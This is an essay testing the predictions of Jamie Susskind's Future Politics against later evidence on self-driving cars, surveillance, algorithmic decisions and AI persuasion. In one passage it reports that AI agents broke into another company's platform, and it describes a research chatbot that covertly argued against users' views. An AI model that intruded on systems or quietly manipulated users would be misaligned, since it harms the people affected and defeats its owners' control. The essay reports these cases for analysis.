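# Jamie Susskind's Future Politics (2018) and its predictions about AI and political power

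## The book and its central prediction

*Future Politics: Living Together in a World Transformed by Tech* (Oxford University Press, 2018) is a work of political theory by Jamie Susskind, a British barrister who studied at Oxford. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, he has held fellowships at Harvard and at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Susskind predicts that digital systems will exert power over people by making some acts impossible, watching what people do and filtering what they see. He also predicts that this power will become concentrated in the state and large technology firms.

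According to Susskind, the central question of twentieth-century politics was how much of collective life the state should determine and how much it should leave to the market and civil society. He would replace it with the question of how far powerful digital systems should direct and control people's lives, and on what terms, according to the publisher's page for the 2020 paperback of *Future Politics*. He wants to supply ideas for arguing about this question and, as Hendrickson noted in the Boston Review, does not aim to make specific regulatory proposals.

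In the Carnegie Council interview *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), Susskind described politics as the collective life of human beings: why people live together, how they order and bind that life, and how they could or should order it differently. He defines it this broadly because someone who looks for politics only in parliaments may overlook a company whose software decides who gets a mortgage. His definition of power is also broad, and applies to firms as readily as to governments. Thwaite's *Literature Review on Elections, Political Campaigning and Democracy* (2019) summarises it as a stable and wide-ranging capacity to get others to do significant things they would not otherwise do, or to keep them from things they might have done.

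### The three trends

Susskind bases his argument on three developments that he expects to continue together. One is "increasingly capable systems", programs that do things people once thought required human creativity. His examples from 2018 include lip-reading, transcribing conversation, reading emotions, and playing chess and Go, and he expects the list to grow.

Susskind uses the term "increasingly integrated technology" to describe how computing is moving from separate machines into the physical world. Computers once filled rooms and later shrank to fit in a pocket. Next, he argues, they will disappear into buildings, appliances, furniture, clothes and even bodies. Thwaite lists five changes involved: technology becomes more pervasive, more connected, more sensitive (more sensors), more "constitutive" (more robots) and more immersive, through virtual and augmented reality. These changes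 blur the line between online and offline.

An "increasingly quantified society" is one in which devices record data on more and more of what people say, do, buy and feel. Susskind wrote in an essay for the Berggruen Institute, *Digital Technology and Government*, that people were by then producing about as much data every two hours as human civilisation had produced up to 2003.

Together the trends produce what Susskind calls the digital lifeworld, a society in which capable systems are everywhere and record most of what people do. Varghese (2026) points out in *Jamie Susskind. Future Politics* that the word "lifeworld" comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who used it for the everyday world that people live in before they reflect on it.

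Susskind expects these technologies to change politics, and not only shopping or transport, because he holds that the way a society gathers, stores, analyses and communicates information is closely related to the way it organises its politics. He supports this with historical examples. The first large empires rose soon after the invention of writing, and political upheaval in Europe followed the printing press. The punch-card machines that processed American census returns in the late nineteenth century laid the technical foundation for IBM. These examples are brief and show only correlation, but they give him a reason to expect that a big change in handling information will affect government too.

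### From code to concentrated power

The central prediction follows from the trends in five steps.

1. Code sets rules. A tweet of more than 280 characters will not send, whatever its writer wants.
2. Code is spreading into cars, buildings and household goods, so more of what people do passes through something that somebody has programmed.
3. The same devices collect data about their users and select what those users see, which gives whoever runs them two further kinds of hold over people.
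4. Behind every system stands a human designer, owner or controller. Those who control the technology will therefore increasingly control everyone else.
5. The state and the large technology firms control the most powerful systems, so power will concentrate in them.

The first four steps would hold even if software came from many small makers, so Susskind gives a separate, economic reason for the concentration of power. In the Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018), he said that the economic system into which the internet was born had concentrated power in those who already held influential positions, although many people had expected the internet's network structure to disperse it. He told Borek in *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics* that network effects, by which a service gains value as more people join it,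 often create monopolies that the market alone will not restrain. The state gains power separately, by taking over technologies for its own use.

The prediction is therefore conditional. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that if people do nothing and let technology follow market logic, they should not be surprised when the results are bad for democracy or justice. Hendrickson put more emphasis on the economics, arguing that YouTube's autoplay function led viewers towards extremist videos because the company sells attention to advertisers. An algorithm that selects videos need not have that effect. If so, much of what Susskind attributes to digital systems results from the business models of the firms that run them, and could change while the technology stayed the same.

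### What kind of forecast it is

Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that he tried to focus on what might happen "10 years hence", or about 2028. He expected people to be living among systems of "almost unimaginable capacity" within 10 or 20 years, by 2038 at the latest. Thwaite's summary describes a transformation over the next century, but it is fairer to judge Susskind by his own shorter timeframe.

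The central prediction has no date or probability. In the passage that Varghese quotes, Susskind predicts only that power will grow more concentrated "over time". A reader in 2026 can therefore ask whether power has moved in the direction Susskind predicted, but cannot show that the prediction is late.

Clegg (2018), in a review titled *Future Politics*, reports that Susskind admits what he says will almost certainly be wrong, like all futurology, but argues that the possible consequences still deserve examination. Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*, called the whole project "doomed to failure", but allowed that carefully reading enough such failures might help to prevent the worst futures.

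Clegg complained more specifically about speed, since a thing can be technically possible for decades before most people buy it. He observed that builders can already put up a house with no net carbon emissions, but hardly anyone lives in one because the existing housing stock is so large and the new kind costs more. He expected the same of self-restocking fridges and self-driving cars. He thought the cars would also face a political problem, because they would kill real people with families, while the lives they saved would be hypothetical. Slow adoption would delay the prediction at the second step of the argument, since rules written into a device bind nobody until people use it, but it wouldn't undermine the prediction's logic.

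Susskind also leaves open how people will respond to the new conditions. Varghese reads him as recommending direct or "wiki" democracy, in which many citizens write the laws themselves, over government by AI or data. Susskind's own statements are more cautious. He told the Centre for Public Impact that he was reluctant to give a definitive blueprint, and in the Berggruen essay he called frequent voting by smartphone possible, "if not necessarily desirable".

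Susskind grants that all-powerful AI might destroy the world, but he mostly sets the subject aside because other writers cover it at length and it can obscure nearer problems. He focuses on the period before any such event, while particular humans still control the machines.

### How the trends have fared

Future Politics includes a forecast that the world would hold at least 40 zettabytes of data by 2020, which Susskind translated into more than three million books for every living person. (A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.) The forecast was too low. The market-research firm IDC, which in 2012 had forecast 40 zettabytes for 2020, estimated in 2021 that the world had created or copied 64.2 zettabytes in 2020 alone. But IDC also found that less than 2 percent of the new data survived into 2021, because most of it was temporary copies. That complicates Susskind's picture of a society that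 forgets nothing, though perhaps not by much, because 2 percent of 64.2 zettabytes is still about 160 gigabytes per person, and a file on somebody's debts or movements takes up very little of that.

The other figure has not held up well. Susskind wrote in the Berggruen essay that a bot had "reportedly" scored 81 percent in the clinical examination for admission to Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, against an average of 72 percent for human doctors. He repeated the comparison in an article in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, adapted in part from the book. The bot belonged to Babylon Health, a London company that collapsed in 2023. Babylon had tested it on questions that the company itself considered representative. The College replied that it had not supplied its examination questions and could not verify the result. Later in 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong found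 no convincing evidence, in *The Lancet*, that Babylon's system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation.

Susskind had offered the score as a sign that machines would one day match or exceed people in political debate. It was poor evidence for that, but the growth in capability it was meant to illustrate did come, by a route he had advised against planning for. He wrote that general AI, which he described as having consciousness and creativity or as able to "think" across many domains, was not "even close". He thought it prudent to assume that AI would go on developing in separate narrow domains, with a distinct system for each task.

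That assumption held for only a few years. In 2026 a single general-purpose model writes software, holds conversations and does scientific work. Chandra and colleagues (October 2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. OpenAI (November 2026), in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, showed that models in the same family can design new proteins, which researchers usually do with specialised biology models. Such models plainly work across many domains, though these results don't settle whether they are conscious.

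Rogan (2019), in *How to survive in a world run by machines*, reports Susskind's view that enough narrow systems behind one interface could give "the impression of general intelligence", and that politics would then face much the same problems whether or not true general intelligence existed. Rogan disagreed. He wrote that the distinction between narrow and general AI was arguably all-important, because as long as AI stayed narrow there was good reason to think it would augment human abilities and remind people how impressive those abilities are.

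The condition on which Rogan's optimism rested no longer holds. Susskind's argument about power has held up better, because it requires capable systems with owners and depends little on how engineers build them. If anything, he understated his case. When one model does a hundred tasks, one company sets the rules for all of them, whereas a hundred narrow systems might have had a hundred different makers.

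### Reception

The book won the Estoril Global Issues Distinguished Book Prize in 2019, and the *Evening Standard* and *Prospect* each named it a book of the year. Reviewers mostly admired its range. Hendrickson called it "remarkably comprehensive", and Patrikarakos, in *Digital Dystopia?*, found it "rigorous and thoughtful". In the Catholic Herald's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*, Jamie Bartlett, who has also written a book on technology and democracy, struggled to find a fault and praised the clear writing. Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's finance minister, liked its balanced tone. He wrote in The Irish Times' *Future Politics* that Susskind sees grounds for both optimism and pessimism and calls above all for vigilance.

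Clegg, who also thought the book important, said it could be a third of the length without losing anything significant. He was tired of the coined terms too, and singled out the passage that defines Deliberative, Direct, Wiki, Data and AI Democracy. Rogan raised a more fundamental doubt, asking whether the dangers to liberty that Susskind describes as unprecedented were more than a continuation of the rationalisation and bureaucracy that Max Weber lamented a century ago. Varghese, returning to the book in May 2026, thought it had become more relevant but found its remedies thin.

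### Coughlin's objections

Coughlin (2019) reviewed *Future Politics* for E-International Relations and accepted most of Susskind's account of power, but named three things that narrow its view of the future.

Coughlin wrote that Susskind sets his argument in a generic capitalist society, whereas real states exist alongside other states. For instance, the digital lifeworld depends on satellites, and states are militarising space, so an anti-satellite weapon could cripple the infrastructure it runs on. Reviewers at the Wavell Room, a British defence site, asked how a military would act in such a world.

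The contest over AI between the United States and China supports this objection. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese downloadable models a security risk and recommended barring them from federal contract work, as The Record (November 2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. This rivalry gives a government a reason to build up technology firms that it might otherwise restrain, which would speed up the concentration that Susskind predicts. It also works against his prediction, because a cheap Chinese model that anyone can download is an alternative to renting one from a large American firm. His five steps don't account for either effect.

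Coughlin also complained that Susskind has no account of nature. In Coughlin's view, capitalism is itself a global ecology, shaped by climate change from outside and by domination from within, and a denser digital lifeworld means more extraction of resources. The rivalry again provides evidence, since in 2023 China put export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The International Energy Agency also expects data centres to double their electricity consumption by 2030 and says that slow grid connections are holding back their growth, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, November 2026). Susskind's second step, in which technology spreads into everything, ignores the resources that spread requires. The omission does not overturn his prediction, but those resources will help decide how fast it comes true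 and who owns the result.

The last objection, from Coughlin, is that Susskind writes as if the future were already on its way and pulling the present towards it. Coughlin thought this overlooked older economic and political conflicts and made political action a matter of willpower, as if readers need only decide to stop being apathetic. Coughlin also noted that Susskind addresses readers as a general "you", never as members of particular classes or groups with their own past struggles.

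This criticism is partly unfair. Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that the outcome was "up for grabs", and he called it a fallacy to think that a social structure must follow because a technology favours it. The complaint about "you" is harder to answer, because he asks citizens in general for vigilance but says less about which of them have the means or motive to act. The American chip controls are an example, since they came out of a trade and security conflict older than the AI models they now hold back.

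## Rules enforced by machines and decisions made from personal data

Susskind calls the first form of digital power "force", meaning technology that makes an act impossible or unavoidable. He explains it with an image from Lawrence Lessig, an American legal scholar who argued some twenty years earlier that computer code works like a kind of law. Susskind said in Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023) that code is more like a locked door than a door marked "do not enter", which people can walk through if they are willing to suffer the consequences.

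Most laws work like a "do not enter" sign, which forbids an act without preventing it. A driver can break the speed limit and will pay a fine only if somebody catches him. If a car's software prevents it from exceeding the limit, the offence never happens, and the state needs no police officer or court. In his essay for the Berggruen Institute, Susskind gave digital rights management as the best early example, since that software had already made some breaches of copyright almost impossible. He added that the manufacturer, rather than the law, might set the limit in such a car. The state can enforce its laws cheaply by putting them into code, but the firms that write the code can also add rules of their own.

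Susskind expects these rules to become adaptive as well as self-enforcing. A self-driving car's speed limit could change with the time of day, the weather, the traffic and the identity of the passenger. The first three are uncontroversial, and many motorways already vary their limits with traffic, but varying limits by identity would mean different law for different people. Virginia has a version of this in which a court decides who gets the stricter rule. Since July 2026, its judges have been able to order some drivers convicted of reckless driving to fit a device that holds the car to the speed limit.

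Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* describes a related hypothetical system, in which people receive personal legal instructions all day about how fast to drive or what they may say online, and the system records any disobedience as evidence for a prosecution. Because people could still disobey, the system would depend more on scrutiny, the second of Susskind's powers, than on force, the first.

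Governments and carmakers have been slow to make speeding impossible in cars that people drive themselves. Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* points out that some vehicle and ride-hailing companies could in theory already prevent speeding, report it to the police or ban users who do it. The European Union has required a speed-assistance system in every new car since July 2024, but legislators let drivers override it even though the technology to prevent speeding existed.

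### The moral objection

Jamie Bartlett, in his admiring review for the Catholic Herald, thought that self-enforcing law might stop citizens from developing moral character. He wrote that people who can never do anything bad can't choose to do good either. One of his examples was a digital currency that taxes the self-employed automatically as they earn, so that nobody would get credit for being honest.

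The objection is weak for speeding. A pedestrian's life matters more than a driver's chance to show restraint, and the driver has plenty of other chances to behave well or badly. The objection gets stronger as the locks multiply, because people with very few opportunities to do wrong get little practice in judging what is wrong. Locks also prevent people from breaking unjust laws in public and accepting the punishment, which helped end several such laws.

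### Susskind's car and Waymo's

Susskind told the Carnegie Council in 2018 that a self-driving car would not exceed the speed limit or park illegally, and would pull over automatically for a police car. All three predictions can now be checked against the robotaxis of Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project.

Susskind's most accurate prediction here was about speeding. In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, said of Waymo's cars, "to our knowledge, they don't speed".

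Waymo's self-driving cars do park illegally. San Francisco gave the company 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, up from 589 in all of 2024, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fleet's rapid growth over that time accounts for part of the rise. The 2026 figure comes to more than 20 tickets a day, and the fines since January 2025 total $957,008.

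Driverless cars did worst at responding to police. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. It also issued two safety recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety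 recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

These results fit a pattern that Susskind's image of the lock leaves out. When software must recognise something before it can apply a rule, the rule fails whenever the recognition does. Software can count the characters in a tweet or compare a car's speed with the limit without this problem, but a car has to recognise a lane closed with cones or an officer waving traffic back. As code moves into the physical world, the second of Susskind's three trends, more of its rules will depend on recognition and can fail in this way.

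California has meanwhile regulated the company through ordinary law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police could cite a company for its cars' moving violations. Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming and then leave it where the registration papers are kept. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the state, or 24 if the officer thought the driving was dangerous, and may lose its permit if it does not.

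The April rules also put adaptive law into practice. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary "do not enter" zone, which companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, and the DMV can limit speed or driving in bad weather when public safety requires it. The state can change the rules for a whole fleet with one message. Passengers cannot make the car speed, but the state still relies on the company to obey the rules, under threat of a penalty.

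### Clegg's forecast of public anger

In his review for Popular Science Books, Brian Clegg predicted slow adoption, partly because it is politically difficult to weigh real deaths against hypothetical lives saved. If self-driving cars cut road deaths worldwide from a million to 250,000, he argued, the families of those 250,000 would still blame the technology.

The safety half of that supposition looks sound so far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for comparable human drivers. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own calculations, but an outside study of earlier data, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar 81 percent reduction in injury crashes per mile over about 50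 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so its figures have little bearing on whether California was right to ban the cars there. Bryan Reimer of MIT also cautions in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software keeps changing, so the record from older miles may not reflect how safe the current car is.

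Clegg was right that adoption would be slow. In the cities and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 4,400 miles for every mile that a Waymo drove by itself. The company now gives more than half a million rides a week and operates in 15 American cities, but the ordinary driver is still far from being bound by the machine-enforced rules Susskind predicted.

It is harder to show that anger over deaths caused the delay. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later, according to NBC Bay Area. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is better evidence for Clegg's view. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path. She survived, but California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the state said the company had withheld video, and General Motors stopped funding the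 robotaxis a little over a year later.

Waymo has had no such reckoning. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving its cars by August 2026, but reported that the Waymos were not considered at fault. However, when a Waymo killed a neighbourhood cat in San Francisco in October 2025, there was an outcry and there were calls for tighter rules, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. KQED also reported that San Francisco's mayor asked the state for new standards after Waymo cars jammed the streets on the Fourth of July.

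Clegg was still right that people judge driverless cars more harshly than human drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the association, which represents state highway safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting what human drivers do. But regulators have held Waymo back over incidents in which nobody was hurt. Clegg correctly predicted the slow pace but was probably wrong, so far, about its main cause. His argument can't be properly tested unless the cars become common enough to kill many people.

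### Do owners control their machines?

Susskind's argument about power depends on the premise that people control the machines. He told the Carnegie Council that algorithms are "ultimately" under the control of their owners and operators, even when those people do not understand how the algorithms work.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the platform of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Susskind had considered the possibility of systems acting outside their owners' control, and Open Letters Review quotes his worry about "autonomous digital systems without human oversight and control". But he treated it as one danger among several, and his main prediction does not allow for it.

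"Control" can mean the ability to switch a system off, or the ability to make it do what its owner wants. Waymo has the first kind, since it took its cars off every freeway in the country within days, but it has less of the second. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving after similar incidents in May 2026. The company made corrections and brought the rides back from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones, even though no one at Waymo had written a rule telling them to.

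Susskind's prediction that power will gather with owners depends mostly on their control over whether a system runs and for whom, which gives them power over the people who depend on it. But some of the rules that bind those people will be accidents that no owner chose, and then there is no good answer to Susskind's demand to know who set a rule and why. In the Berggruen essay, he sensibly concluded that there is a strong argument against using a system in public administration if nobody can explain its decisions.

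### Being watched

Scrutiny is power that comes from gathering and analysing data about people. In a conversation with the Centre for Public Impact, Susskind said that people who know they are being watched discipline themselves, and that the more a government or firm knows about people, the more easily it can influence them with "tailor-made carrots and sticks".

The first claim depends on people knowing they are being watched. The effect described in the second doesn't, and may be stronger when they are unaware. Susskind also told Borek that people were growing more comfortable with almost constant data-gathering. If he is right, surveillance should deter people less but remain just as effective for sorting and steering them.

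Some of the best evidence for deterrence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the American National Security Agency was collecting. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. Views fell sharply after the revelations, and the longer-term trend also changed. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Both studies examine a single event, so a change in the news could account for some of the drop. Still, reading an encyclopaedia is legal, and these readers seem to have avoided the articles merely because reading them might look bad.

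Street cameras have a more modest effect. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), Eric Piza and colleagues pooled forty years of research and found about 13 percent less crime in places with cameras than in comparable places without them. The effect was largest in car parks. This is a useful reduction, but most crime continued despite the cameras. Susskind's first claim is therefore true, but the effect is weaker than a phrase like "discipline ourselves" suggests.

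British police have since added live facial recognition to cameras. Software measures the faces of people who walk past and compares them with a watchlist. If it finds a likely match, it alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from the technology in the year to September 2025, after scanning more than three million faces, about one arrest for every 3,300 scans. It counted ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. In January 2026 the government announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans for forces in England and Wales from 10 to 50.

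This is close to what Susskind meant by a supercharged state, one in which technology has greatly expanded the means of surveillance and enforcement. No force could post enough officers to compare three million faces with a list of thousands. The practice is milder than his forecast in one respect. He expected watchers to "remember everything about us for a long time", whereas the Metropolitan Police says it almost immediately deletes the face data of people who do not match the list. But this is a policy, and the cameras would work just as well if the police kept the data for longer.

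### From data to decisions

Personal data can affect people without their noticing, because organisations use it to decide who gets what. Susskind's examples are jobs, credit, insurance and prison sentences. He objects to treating private organisations' decisions as merely commercial, since they determine whether people can get things they need. He also grants that a well-made algorithm could be fairer than the person it replaces.

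Susskind's favourite statistic on the subject is weak. He told the Carnegie Council that "72 percent of résumés are now not seen by human eyes", and in the Berggruen essay he introduced the same figure with "it is said" and gave no source. Cathy O'Neil had printed it in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). It goes back at least to a 2012 Mashable article on getting past screening software, whose writer had co-founded a company that sold a tool for doing so. The figure doesn't seem to come from any study. Even if it were right, it wouldn't show that algorithms had rejected those applicants, because recruiters may have stopped reading once they had found enough good candidates.

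A survey of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany, reported by Joseph Fuller and colleagues in *Hidden Workers* (2021), gives firmer evidence for the general point. More than 90 percent of employers with recruitment software used it to filter or rank applicants at the start. Eighty-eight percent also said the process screened out qualified candidates for skilled jobs because they did not match the exact criteria.

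An American lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday, may settle who is legally responsible for such screening. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none, and that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, which could make it liable under discrimination law. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over who had used the system since September 2020 to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and the ruling did not decide that question.

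The possible scale is enormous, because Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period. A flaw in software that thousands of firms share could shut an applicant out of all of them, whereas a prejudiced manager can do so at only one. This captures Susskind's worry more precisely than his statistic about résumés does.

The European Union's highest court ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. Evidence on the fairness of algorithmic lending is mixed. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers in America paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same risk. At online lenders that used algorithms instead of loan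 officers, the gap was about as large as at other lenders for one main type of mortgage, and smaller for some loans of another type.

Susskind exaggerated when he wrote that algorithms play a growing role in determining the length of prison terms. The leading American decision, State v. Loomis (2016), allowed a Wisconsin judge to look at a defendant's computer-generated risk score but forbade judges to use such scores to decide how severe a sentence should be. That limit is hard for a judge to follow after seeing the score. The defendant could not inspect how the program weighed his answers, because its maker treated that as a trade secret.

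In March 2024 The New York Times reported that a man in Washington State had seen his car insurance premium rise by 21 percent. When he asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file, he received 258 pages, including details of 640 trips that he and his wife had made in their Chevrolet. The car had not limited their speed, but it had recorded how they drove, and the file marked speeding, hard braking and sharp acceleration. General Motors had supplied the data. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer regulator, finalised an order that bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

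## Control of what people perceive and the future of democracy

Susskind uses "perception-control" to mean power over what people see and hear of the world. As he explained to the Carnegie Council, people rely on software to filter their news and search results, so the software determines what reaches them. This shapes which problems they care about, and therefore which problems get onto the political agenda. Problems that don't get onto the agenda go unsolved because nobody proposes to change anything.

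Suppose a factory pollutes a river and a local reporter writes about it. If few people click on the story, a feed that ranks stories by clicks will show it to even fewer. The council may then never receive a complaint, although nobody has banned the story or lied about it.

Editors could control what people perceive long before software could. Mind Matters' *Should robots run for office?*, a hostile reply to an extract from the book, points out that in the 1960s a story the media chose to bury usually stayed buried, whereas people can now look for other views in private. But a newspaper's readers all see the same front page and can argue about what it leaves out. Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that one person's "slice of reality" may be quite different from another's, which makes omissions harder to notice.

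Experiments on social media give this part of his theory mixed support. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. This changed what people saw but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched some American users from a chronological feed to X's algorithm for seven weeks. Those users moved towards conservative positions, particularly on which policies should have priority. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. The second experiment fits Susskind's account well, since he expected filters to change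 people's priorities, though the algorithm did not change which party they supported.

Chatbots are becoming filters too. Campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried to shape what chatbots told voters about their candidates, according to Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026). The technology chief of Run for Something, a group that recruits progressive candidates, said candidates had "more control than they realize". If so, a filter's owner shares some of the power over what people perceive with anyone who learns to influence what the filter shows.

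### Chatbots that out-argue people

In his essay for the Berggruen Institute, Susskind predicted that bots would surpass people in debate and have faces, voices and personalities designed to persuade. The most capable bots would probably belong to wealthy owners, whose interests would take up a growing share of public discussion while "lightning-fast systems" crowded citizens out. Neudert (2018) had warned of much the same thing that August in *Future elections may be swayed by intelligent, weaponized chatbots*. Susskind also thought that public-spirited bots could make debate more constructive.

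*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the claim about debate. In its experiments on opinion, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

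The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. They also moved it 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

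Susskind was right that machines would out-argue people, at least in writing. The systems that did so had no faces or voices, and their speed mattered more than charm. They wrote almost 300 words at once, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When researchers limited an AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

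Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to control of perception. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

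This supports Susskind's view that machines can win an argument, but counts against the fear that a chatbot can quietly change its users' minds during ordinary use. It does not test a chatbot that leaves a subject out altogether, which is the kind of power Susskind described to the Carnegie Council.

Neither experiment measured how anyone voted, or whether bots crowd citizens out of debate. The comparison with canvassers also gives little indication of who will own the most persuasive AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence could go to rich users or to the companies that build the models, since a company can decide which positions its model will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and grassroots campaigners.

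### What happened in the midterms

Some small campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) described Ace Parsi, a Democrat running an uphill race in West Virginia, who used them although he was "personally pretty against AI". Parsi was not the kind of wealthy owner Susskind had in mind.

The difficulty was getting voters to answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, contacting 100,000 voters would lead to 170 to 340 long conversations. If each worked as well as the open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the campaign would change 36 to 71 minds on one policy, and many of those might soon change back.

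Tadepalli also argues that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than his reply rates, because Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, and advertisements differ from conversations. The reply rates agree with Simon's argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that being persuasive is easy but getting people's attention is difficult. Simon thinks changing a view somebody already holds is harder still. He also cites an estimate of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, against $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign must still pay to reach people.

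The claim that machines and paid agents crowd out citizens has better support in official consultations, where officials have to accept whatever arrives. Schneier's *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* (2020) describes how a Harvard student, Max Weiss, generated 1,000 distinct comments on a proposal about Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Administrators accepted them as genuine until he told them they were fake. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the federal communications regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for 8.5 million of them, but a single college student had submitted 7.7 million for the other side. Citizens were drowned out in this case, but it did not take great wealth.

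### The evidence Susskind had in 2018

Susskind supported his prediction with figures for bots on Twitter. In the Berggruen essay, he wrote that "nonhuman entities" had produced about 20 percent of tweets about the 2016 American election and 30 percent of Twitter traffic about Brexit before the vote. He also wrote that bots had produced around two-thirds of the discussion about a caravan of Central American migrants, but gave the figure as 60 percent in *Chatbots Are a Danger to Democracy* (2018), an article for The New York Times.

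The American figure matches an estimate by Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara, who used software to judge which accounts were automated. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (2020), Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser tested the same kind of software on accounts already known to be human or automated. It mistook many people for bots and many bots for people. The Brexit figure seems to come from Philip Howard and Bence Kollanyi, who found in 2016 that fewer than 1 percent of the accounts they sampled had posted almost a third of the messages. Some of those accounts were automated, but people can post a great deal too.

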